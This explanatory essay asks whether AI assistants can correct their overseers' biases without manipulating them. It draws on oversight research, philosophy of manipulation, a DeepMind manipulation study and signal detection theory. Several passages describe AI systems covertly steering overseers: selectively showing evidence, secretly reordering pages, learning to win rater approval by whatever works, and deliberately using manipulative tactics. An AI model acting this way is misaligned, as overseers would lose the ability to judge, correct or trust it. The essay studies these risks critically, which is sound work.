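# Can AI assistants correct their overseers' biases without manipulating them?

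## Overseers, their biases and the ways of correcting them

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people check what AI systems produce or do and have the power to correct, reject or stop it. An overseer is a person whose judgement of an AI system's output or conduct has consequences for that system. People make predictable errors of judgement, which psychologists have catalogued since the early 1970s. Developers now build AI assistants to help overseers judge, and the assistant may be a separate system or the one under review. It could correct the overseer's errors, but it could also push the overseer towards a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

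### Who checks AI systems, and why they want help

Some overseers work before a model is released. Raters score or compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of what they rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators test models for false statements, deception or unsafe conduct. Other overseers work after release. AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing files and running commands, stop to ask for permission or submit finished work for review. Often the user who wanted the task done also has to oversee it.

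Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, argue that human overseers are fast becoming the weakest part of oversight, because AI outputs are growing longer and more complex while human attention is not growing to match. In fact-checking, AI can already be more accurate than individual people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, who might have done better. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, a majority vote of humans was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater.

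The figures for agents are worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company then paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. Still, if the testers had simply never cared, the drop from 17% to 5% would be hard to explain. Claude Code users also do not approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent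 submits for approval.

Engineers call this pattern approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the signs that reviewing actions one at a time is under strain, and notes that attackers may learn to induce it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents harms the people who do it. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails. Agents make this worse because they generate plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and because users must pursue a goal and guard against harm at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired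 overseers approve whatever reads fluently, developers treat approval as a sign of success, and training then favours confident, skimmable summaries that make careful review even less likely.

This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is thin (self-reports by programmers, and early brain-activity measurements from people writing essays with AI). A sceptic could say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is already running. That seems right about how hard the user's task is, but it does not show that the damage to skill is lasting.

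Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Most proposals use AI to help the human. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer, two AIs can argue opposite sides before a human judge, or an AI can split a hard question into easier ones. Results so far are mixed, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

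### Bias and random error

*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgment of a person or group and a true value or norm. A cognitive bias is therefore an error with a direction, unlike random error.

Suppose the evidence in a report makes its conclusion 50% likely to be true, and four reviewers estimate 40, 60, 45 and 55. Each is wrong, but the average is exactly right. Four others estimate 70, 75, 80 and 75. They agree with one another better than the first four did, and their average is 25 points too high. Statisticians separate the two parts with an identity:

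mean squared error = bias² + variance

For the first group this gives 0 + 62.5, and for the second 625 + 12.5. Adding reviewers and averaging their answers reduces the variance but not the bias. Similarly, a majority vote among the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% but no further, which left it below the AI rater's. Voting cancels mistakes that raters make independently, but not mistakes that most of them share.

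The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defends a similar account, in which objectionable biases are systematic departures from a norm. On this account, a basketball referee who calls a certain collision one way or the other at random is incompetent but not biased. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers the counterexample of a referee who always blames the attacker for that collision, whichever team the attacker plays for. This referee is systematically wrong, yet few people would call him biased, since he favours nobody. The objection fits ordinary usage, but psychologists use the word as Kelly does, and their sense is more useful for overseers, because an overseer who always misjudges the same kind of case does harm whether or not she favours anyone.

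### One reviewer and one report

In an invented case, an AI agent at a water company writes a report on a series of pump failures. The agent blames a faulty batch of seals, gives this explanation a 90% probability and recommends replacing every seal. An engineer, Lena, must approve the report or send it back. An impartial reader of the evidence in the report would put the probability at about 50%.

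Lena has suspected the seals for weeks. She closely reads the page of complaints about the supplier but skims the page showing that pumps with older seals fail just as often. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs and dismiss information that contradicts them. Von Felten (2025) points out in *Beyond Isolation* that researchers have also observed it in experts who use AI.

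Lena sees the 90% estimate in the first line, thinks it's a little high and settles on 80%. She would have settled on a much lower number if she had studied the evidence before seeing any estimate. This effect of a first figure or verdict on later judgment is called anchoring. It makes overseers more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own.

A table in the report shows 41 failures among pumps with the new seals, but the maintenance log in the appendix lists 14. Lena notices the mismatch and accepts the table's figure, because the system "will have done the sums". Accepting an automated suggestion even when it is wrong is called automation bias.

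Asked afterwards whether any of this affected her, Lena says no, but mentions a colleague who trusts the machine far too much. The bias blind spot is the tendency to miss one's own biases while seeing them in others. It matters more than its modest place in the story suggests, since an overseer who sees no bias in herself has no reason to ask for help with it. (Had she merely misread 14 as 19 because the print was small, that would be random error. Tomorrow she might misread it as 11.)

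These biases can conflict. If Lena had suspected the power supply instead, confirmation bias would have inclined her to reject the report, while automation bias would have inclined her to accept it. An assistant that made her less stubborn could then also make her more deferential.

### Four ways to correct a bias

Debiasing means any intervention that aims to reduce a cognitive bias. Long before the verdict, Lena's employer could train her to know what errors to expect in AI reports and to tell fluent text from correct text. Another option is a prompt at the moment of decision. The inventory of remedies in Mitchell and colleagues includes having the reviewer record her own view before the system reveals its recommendation, and asking her questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before she approves anything important. A designer can also change what the reviewer sees, for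 instance by placing the log beside the table or leaving out the 90%. Finally, the assistant can try to persuade her by arguing that the seals are probably not to blame and explaining why. Persuasion gives the assistant the most direct influence on the verdict, and none of the inventory's six categories covers it.

The methods in these families also differ in whether they nudge people or boost them. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008, predictably alters people's behaviour by changing how choices appear to them, without removing options or much changing the financial incentives. In their example, given in Herzog and Hertwig's review *Boosting* (2025), putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. A boost builds a skill that people can then use on their own. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), who set out the contrast in detail, add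 that a boost must be open about its aim because it works only if the person cooperates, whereas some nudges work on people who never notice them.

They also suggest telling the two apart by removing the intervention. Behaviour should go back to what it was after a nudge is removed, while the effect of a successful boost should persist. If Lena's screen puts contrary evidence at the top, she may judge better for as long as it does so. If she learns to look for contrary evidence herself, she can still do it when she works on paper.

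Medical statistics provide a standard example of a boost. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Most people cannot work out from these percentages how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The problem is much easier with counts. Of 100 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 90 healthy people, 9 also test positive. So 9 of the 18 people who test positive, or half, have the disease. Gigerenzer reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists drew the right conclusion about a mammogram from percentages, and 87% did after learning to translate them into counts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would class giving someone the counts for one problem as a short-term boost, and teaching them to do the translation themselves as a long-term boost.

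The border is blurry. Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as "educative" nudges, and a reminder that Lena sees every day may well become a habit.

### Biased by what standard?

We can call one of Lena's habits a bias only if we can say what an unbiased verdict would have been. The simplest standard is a known answer. The designers of Anthropic's study had made a command dangerous, so testers who approved it made a mistake. But even known answers depend on researchers' decisions. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the correct labels came from other, more reliable human raters. The researchers counted "disputed" and "unsupported" sentences as inaccurate, and they scored "can't confidently assess" as an error, even when a rater was sensible not to guess.

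When nobody knows the right answer, consistency can serve as a test of an overseer's verdicts. If Lena approves the report when the 90% comes first and rejects the same report when it comes last, one of her verdicts is wrong, whatever broke the pumps. But consistency is a weak standard by itself, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent.

Without a standard to judge against, a bias and a reasonable change of mind can look the same. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same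 months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, and the drop in comments is some evidence for it. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more code because it had improved.

The most contested standard is a theory of good reasoning, such as logic, probability theory or rational choice theory (the assumption that people weigh all options and take the one with the highest utility). Gigerenzer argues that psychologists and economists apply these theories where they do not belong and so find biases that are not there, a habit he calls the "bias bias". He says researchers mistake random error for systematic error, overlook that small samples behave differently from large ones, or treat an intelligent inference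 as a logical blunder. Herzog and Hertwig make a related case for heuristics, simple rules of thumb that ignore part of the information. The optimising theories set a fair standard in "small worlds", where all options and probabilities are known, but in "large worlds", where much is unknown, a simple rule can predict as well as a complex method or better.

Gigerenzer also questions whether biases cause harm. He cites a review by Arkes and colleagues (2016) of more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). In theory, a trader could drain such a person of money, but none of the studies showed this happening. Gigerenzer concedes that a lack of evidence of harm does not prove there is none.

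Some of this applies to overseers. Lena's trust in the table would be a sound shortcut if the agent's tables had been right a thousand times in a row. A user who approves nearly every prompt is also following a rule that is nearly always right, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands. But the rule fails on the rare dangerous command, and catching those commands is the reason for having an overseer. So the objection is strongest against biases defined by abstract logic and weakest where a planted error shows the harm the shortcut can do.

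Calling a judgment biased can also be political, because whoever picks the standard can decide whose judgment looks defective. In 1994 an Alaska jury awarded $5.3 billion to fishermen and others harmed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Gigerenzer recounts that Exxon then quietly funded research with mock juries and used the results to argue on appeal that jurors are generally incapable of setting such damages. Kelly argues more generally that our own views of a topic shape whom we call biased. An AI developer could describe reviewers who keep rejecting its system as biased against automation, and an assistant built on that description would "correct" them towards approval. The critics have a position of their own too. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Herzog all work at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and their case for boosts over nudges is stronger if human judgment is less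 flawed.

### The corrector's influence on the verdict

Even with an agreed standard and an honest developer, whoever corrects a judge's errors gains influence over the verdict, and the judge is poorly placed to notice when the correction is itself wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an experimental version of this problem, called consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it.

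 In consultancies with human advisers, many of the judge's errors arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence.

Help that isn't meant to mislead can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks relevant to AI safety, some with an AI assistant and some without. One assistant offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores, so that raters would not defer to its top answer. On questions that the underlying model got wrong alone, three-person panels were 36.7% accurate without the assistant and 20.6% accurate with it. On questions the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the assistant. A second assistant, which split the task into parts and filled in most of them, showed the same pattern, although overall accuracy was 64.5% with it and 62.5% without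 it. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the assistance caused the differences. But they fit a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, and a better average score does not show whether the overseer's judgment has improved. For example, suppose Lena's assistant warns her that the 90% figure has anchored her and that 50% is more accurate. She moves to 50%, which happens to be correct. But she might have moved to 20% just as readily if the assistant had suggested that instead.

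## When correcting a bias counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons she can weigh, and coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. They disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) groups theories roughly by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. The dispute matters here because several debiasing methods work through the same mental shortcuts that manipulators exploit.

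### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator affects someone's decision in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Because she doesn't know about the influence, she can't allow for it when making up her mind, so the deeper harm is to her autonomy, whatever happens to her other interests. Suppose you want to drink less, and your friends secretly arrange for articles about the calories in alcohol to appear in your feed. On this account they have manipulated you, even though you end up doing what you wanted. AI researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden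 from them.

Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are obvious and most people still call them manipulative. Defenders of the view answer that a person who sees the pressure and gives in has either acted on a bad reason or met a force she could not resist, and that the second is coercion. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether his method shows the other person a real reason to do what he wants.

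Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising clearly qualifies, while a sign warning of deer on a remote road clearly does not. Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, so there are many degrees in between. Giving people facts does not normally count as manipulation, but he makes an exception for facts that fix attention on one aspect of a choice and make it look more important than it is.

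Some judgments are rightly automatic, though, and it seems possible to manipulate those too. Sunstein credits this difficulty to the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who discusses it in a published reply (Barnhill 2016). For example, an assistant could undermine the engineer Lena's trained sense that a pump sounds wrong without affecting her deliberation. More recently, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein has described manipulation as trickery that prevents people from deliberating, a narrower idea than failing to engage them.

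*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer tries to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what he himself considers ideal for her. Ideally, her beliefs are true, and she attends to the ones that bear on her decision. Her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions fit the situation and draw her attention to its features only as much as those features matter.

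Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of the ideal so that manipulation, like lying, depends on whether the person is sincere. A man who sincerely says that the earth is flat is wrong, but he isn't lying. A drawback is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears doesn't count as manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers judge the influence against an objective ideal instead.

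All of these accounts were first developed for people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what carries over to machines. Instead of a definition, they offer four features of manipulation, including incentive, intent and covertness. A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. A causal diagram would then show a path from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward. If a developer rewards Lena's assistant for the ratings she gives it, one such path runs through her mood. A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

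*Harm* is the most contentious of the four. An obvious measure is how much worse off a person is than she would have been without the system, but people change anyway, and somebody has to decide which changes count as natural and which as bad. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. They leave open what she has to know. Hardly anyone understands how an AI system reaches its outputs, so on a strict reading almost everything it does would be covert.

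### Four corrections compared

Four ways in which Lena's assistant might correct her view of the pump report bring out the differences.

- **Tutorial.** Before the report arrives, the assistant offers her a lesson on anchoring and explains why. She accepts.
- **Reordering.** Without telling her, it moves the page on the older seals above the 90% estimate, so that the pull of what she reads first works against the pull of the 90%.
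- **Emotional appeal.** It describes a hospital ward without water after a wrongly diagnosed pump fails again. Alarmed, Lena sends the report back, which is the correct verdict.
- **Selection.** The assistant's own conclusion is that the power supply is to blame. It shows her only findings that point that way, all of them true.

None of the authors discusses these cases, so the table applies their tests to new ground.

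| Case | Susser and colleagues: is the influence hidden? | Sunstein: does it fail to engage reflection? | Noggle: does it aim away from the ideal? | Carroll and colleagues: which features does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | No | No | No | Perhaps incentive and intent, but it is open and she agreed to it |
| Reordering | Yes | Partly: she weighs the evidence but not the effect of its order | No, if the aim is an accurate estimate | Covert; harm doubtful |
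| Emotional appeal | No, if she recognises it as an appeal | Yes, if alarm takes the place of weighing | Only if it is meant to cause more alarm than the assistant's own view of the facts supports | Mostly open; no bad outcome |
| Selection | Yes, if she does not know that anything is missing | Yes: she cannot weigh what she never sees | Yes, if the assistant treats the missing findings as relevant | Covert; harmful if the conclusion is wrong |

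No one considers the tutorial manipulative, but nearly everyone condemns the selection. People disagree about the middle two because the tests depend on different things: what Lena knows, how she thinks, and what the assistant aims at. If the assistant announced the reordering, the influence would no longer be hidden, but its aim would be the same. Its effect on her reflection might also stay much the same, though whether the announcement would weaken it is an empirical question. With the emotional appeal, Lena can already see that the story about the ward is meant to move her, yet it may leave her no calmer or more thoughtful than a hidden trick would.

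Selection is the most worrying case in practice, because every sentence the assistant shows Lena would pass a fact-check. Sunstein's examples include a campaign advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who wants you to miss a flight and tells you about real, recent plane crashes. Noggle also counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation, but his account has a gap. If the assistant did not recognize the missing findings as relevant because its own analysis was lopsided, then on his account it made a mistake but did not manipulate Lena, even though she is misled either way.

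### Using one bias to cancel another

The reordering is the hardest case to judge. Suppose the 90% raises Lena's estimate from 50% to 80%, and reading the contrary page first lowers it by 30 points. She ends up back at 50%, which is the right answer, but both biases still affect her judgment.

Noggle offers the best defence of this. He argues that the same technique can be manipulation or "non-rational counselling" depending on its intended result. If you describe starving children vividly so that I give their suffering the weight you sincerely think it deserves, you have not manipulated me. A therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what is worth doing is giving therapy. Lena's case looks similar. Her estimate was skewed before the assistant intervened, because the agent had put a large number in the first line of its report.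 If the assistant had left the page alone, she would still have been under the agent's influence.

The defence of the reordering has to rest on its aim. It is not enough to add, as defenders of nudges often do, that something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers, but who is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also denies the premise, on the grounds that psychologists have had to work hard to find framing effects that make a real difference and that many ways of putting a choice give about the same result on average. Even where some frame is unavoidable, nobody has to design it to produce a particular choice, just as old cities came to have streets without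 a planner.

Whether Noggle's theory counts a correction as manipulation can depend on whether we apply it to a single fact or to the person's whole state of mind. In a later paper, *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he says that drawing attention to a fact is manipulative if it makes the fact stand out more than its true importance warrants. To offset the 90%, the assistant may have to do exactly that with the page on older seals. Lena's final estimate would then be closer to the ideal, but the attention she gives that page would be further from it.

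A correction based on reviewers' average error can also make some of them less accurate. A second reviewer, Tom, ignores the 90% and correctly estimates 50% unaided. The average of his estimate and Lena's 80% is 65%, which is 15 points too high. If the assistant reorders the evidence just enough to lower each estimate by 15 points, Lena's falls to 65% and Tom's to 35%. Their average is then correct, and their mean squared error falls from 450 to 225, but Tom's estimate is now 15 points too low.

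A defender can reply that we correct instruments this way all the time. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, we can reasonably subtract two kilos without repairing the spring. The assistant could learn from experiments how far an opening figure shifts the typical reviewer's estimate, so it would not need to know the answer in advance. Halving the squared error is a real gain, especially where a wrong verdict puts other people at risk.

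The best answer to that, I think, has to do with what an overseer is for.

Unlike the scale, Lena makes a decision, and her approval is supposed to be a check on the machines. If an assistant can set her estimate by rearranging pages, her approval adds little to what the assistant had already worked out. If the assistant's aim or figures were wrong, the same method would lead her to a wrong answer, and she would have no way to notice. Massimo Renzo, whose view is described in the encyclopedia, makes a related point about well-meant manipulation between people. Even when I manipulate you into reaching your own goal, I have not treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

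Consent would remove much of this objection. Carroll and colleagues accept that a person can ask a system to influence her, as a student might ask it to choose exercises that will improve her mathematics. Lena could agree beforehand that the assistant may rearrange evidence to counter anchoring, and she could look at the original order whenever she liked. Often, though, the assistant could avoid using a second bias. It could withhold the 90% until she had written down her own estimate, which would remove the cause without requiring a guess about how suggestible she is. Koralus prefers assistants that ask questions and leave the inquiry open. Where such options exist, secretly cancelling one bias with another is hard to justify, even if it makes the verdict more accurate. Using a second bias is easier to justify when nobody can remove the original one and the overseer has agreed to the method.

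### Influence that nobody intended

The assistant could also learn to exploit Lena's biases without aiming to and without anyone having planned it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A language model learns from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation to imitate. And if developers reward a model for human approval, it has an incentive to win approval by whatever means work. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the tone misled the people who rated their answers. Similarly, Lena's assistant might have learned to put agreeable evidence first because reviewers gave it higher ratings when it did.

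Philosophers were already debating how much intent manipulation between people requires. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, whose extravagant gifts make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Joan seems to be manipulating them, even though she doesn't consciously intend to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to answer whether machines manipulate people. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, that it does and so machines do not manipulate, or that machines manipulate in a looser sense. We could also use Klenk's account, since a system that selects whatever works, without regard to whether it gives people reasons, fits his description of carelessness rather well. Or we could blame the designers for taking too little care.

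Carroll and colleagues see a problem with defining manipulation without intent. A system that tries actions at random might once do something covert and harmful, and "manipulation" seems the wrong word for an accident. But including intent requires measuring it. Under one proposal they discuss, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an action is intended if the system performed it, could have done otherwise, and rated it at least as good as any alternative by its own goals and its own model of the world. Researchers can't directly read a language model's goals or its model of the world, however. Another proposal is to infer intent from behaviour by changing what an action leads to and seeing whether the system adapts. If putting agreeable evidence first stopped raising the assistant's ratings, and further training then produced some other way of pleasing reviewers, that would suggest the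 purpose of the influence had been to raise ratings.

Intent is more useful to an overseer for predicting what a system will do than for deciding whether to object. A system that reliably pursues approval is likely to find another way to get it when a developer blocks the first, whereas an accident probably won't recur. But Lena is equally misled either way, and the developer is still responsible for fixing the problem. Noggle wanted intent in the definition partly because a rule against manipulation is no use to people who cannot tell when they are breaking it. He suggested that people examine their own motives, but a developer can hardly rely on a model to do the same.

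### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, measured both for one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Drawing on several of the accounts above, it defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting information. Under this definition, manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect her deliberation, but it does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the result is bad for her.

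On this definition, the secret reordering could be harmful even though Lena reaches the right answer. However, Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish nudging from manipulation, and do not say where the line between them falls. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, defines manipulation more narrowly, as tricking people into harmful choices, so a trick that produced a correct verdict would not count. The European Union's AI Act is narrower still, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

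The nine studies had 10,101 participants (3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India). Each study concerned public policy, finance or health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example about a proposed policy or how to divide money between two invented funds. About a third then read a fixed set of information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics in half of these chats, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other half. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

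The researchers measured how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics (*propensity*) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or acted (*efficacy*). An AI judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when they did not. These figures cover only public policy, where the researchers had checked the judge against human ratings.

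Using more tactics did not reliably increase the model's influence. In public policy, both versions of the model outdid the cards on three of the four measures of belief and behaviour, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, both again outdid the cards on three measures, and the version with manipulative instructions did better than the other on only one, strengthening the view a person already leaned towards. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views, while the version with them was more likely than either alternative to reverse a view. Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

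Individual tactics had no consistent effect either. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change of belief, two other tactics were correlated with more, and none was significantly correlated with what people did. These are correlations within conversations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch manipulation by searching transcripts for suspicious tactics. More than 90% of the responses from the version without manipulative instructions contained none of the eight tactics, and in public policy that version was about as influential as the one with them. But it hid its goal from the people it was talking to, so on the hidden-influence account it was manipulating them too.

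The efficacy figures are hard to interpret, however. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who were convinced by honest arguments. A conversation may also hold attention better than a set of cards, whatever tactics it contains. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison. The stakes were small, and King warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The studies also had no correct answer against which to score participants' final opinions, so someone the model talked out of a foolish investment would count as influenced, just like someone it talked into one.

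## How to tell better judgment from a shifted verdict

An overseer who catches more flaws after getting an assistant may have become better at telling flawed work from sound work, or she may have become more suspicious of everything. Her catch rate alone can't distinguish the two. Overall accuracy is also unreliable, because it depends on how common flaws are. If 80% of outputs are sound, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 80% of the time.

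Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell better judgment from a shifted verdict. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell flawed work from sound work, from her decision threshold, which is how much evidence of a flaw she needs before she rejects the work.

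### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose each output leaves the engineer Lena with an impression of how suspect it is. Flawed outputs look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, so wherever she draws the line she will make some mistakes. Let H be the share of flawed outputs she rejects and F the share of sound outputs she rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

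d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. It is zero if she rejects flawed and sound outputs equally often. The threshold, c, is zero if she draws the line midway between the groups, positive if she is reluctant to reject, and negative if she is quick to reject.

Now give her 100 outputs, 80 sound and 20 flawed, and compare her unaided verdicts with those she reaches using two different assistants.

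| | H | F | Flaws caught | Sound outputs rejected | Right verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 10% | 8 | 8 | 80 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Assistant A | 60% | 20% | 12 | 16 | 76 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Assistant B | 60% | 10% | 12 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Both assistants raise the catch rate from 40% to 60%. But A mostly moved the threshold. Had Lena simply decided to be stricter, with no help at all, she could have caught the same 12 flaws while rejecting about 22% of the sound outputs instead of 20%. B improved judgment, since she catches the extra flaws without rejecting any more sound work. (Her c falls with B too, because c is measured from the midpoint between the groups, and the groups have moved apart.)

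Accuracy can mislead in the other direction. If Lena became more lenient, catching 20% of flaws and rejecting 3% of sound outputs, her d' would hardly change, at 1.04. But she would now be right about 82 times in 100, even though she would catch half as many flaws as before.

Moving the threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Assistant A catches four more flaws at the price of eight more wrongful rejections, which is a good trade if a missed flaw costs more than twice as much as a wrongful rejection. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common flaws are, how sensitive the reviewer is and what each kind of mistake costs:

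best c = ln[(sound ÷ flawed) × (cost of a wrongful rejection ÷ cost of a missed flaw)] / d'

For unaided Lena, if a missed flaw and a wrongful rejection are equally bad, this gives ln(4)/1.03, or about 1.35, so she should reject very little. If a missed flaw is four times as bad, the best c is 0 and she should reject far more than she does. People tend to adjust their thresholds too little. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calls this "sluggish beta" and cites studies of it in factory inspection, dental images and military targets. So a push from an assistant might well help. But the overseer and her employer should decide how many wrongful rejections a caught flaw is worth, and an assistant that quietly moves her threshold takes that decision away from them.

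### A training game that may only have taught suspicion

Researchers can mistake a shifted threshold for better judgment. *Bad News* is a browser game meant to protect people against misinformation by having them spread it within the game. In its first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, which the evaluators took as preliminary evidence that the game worked. But players who had come to distrust all news would also have given fake headlines lower ratings. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis, by two of the three, of all the data then available. In all but two cases, the game made people more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling false from true.

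One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, who saw different headlines before and after the game. The later headlines may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no significant change in sensitivity or threshold.

The dispute is still open, even though both sides use signal detection theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind did improve discrimination, without making people more inclined to distrust everything. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, also ran the first evaluation of the game, while Higham's group has long criticised it.

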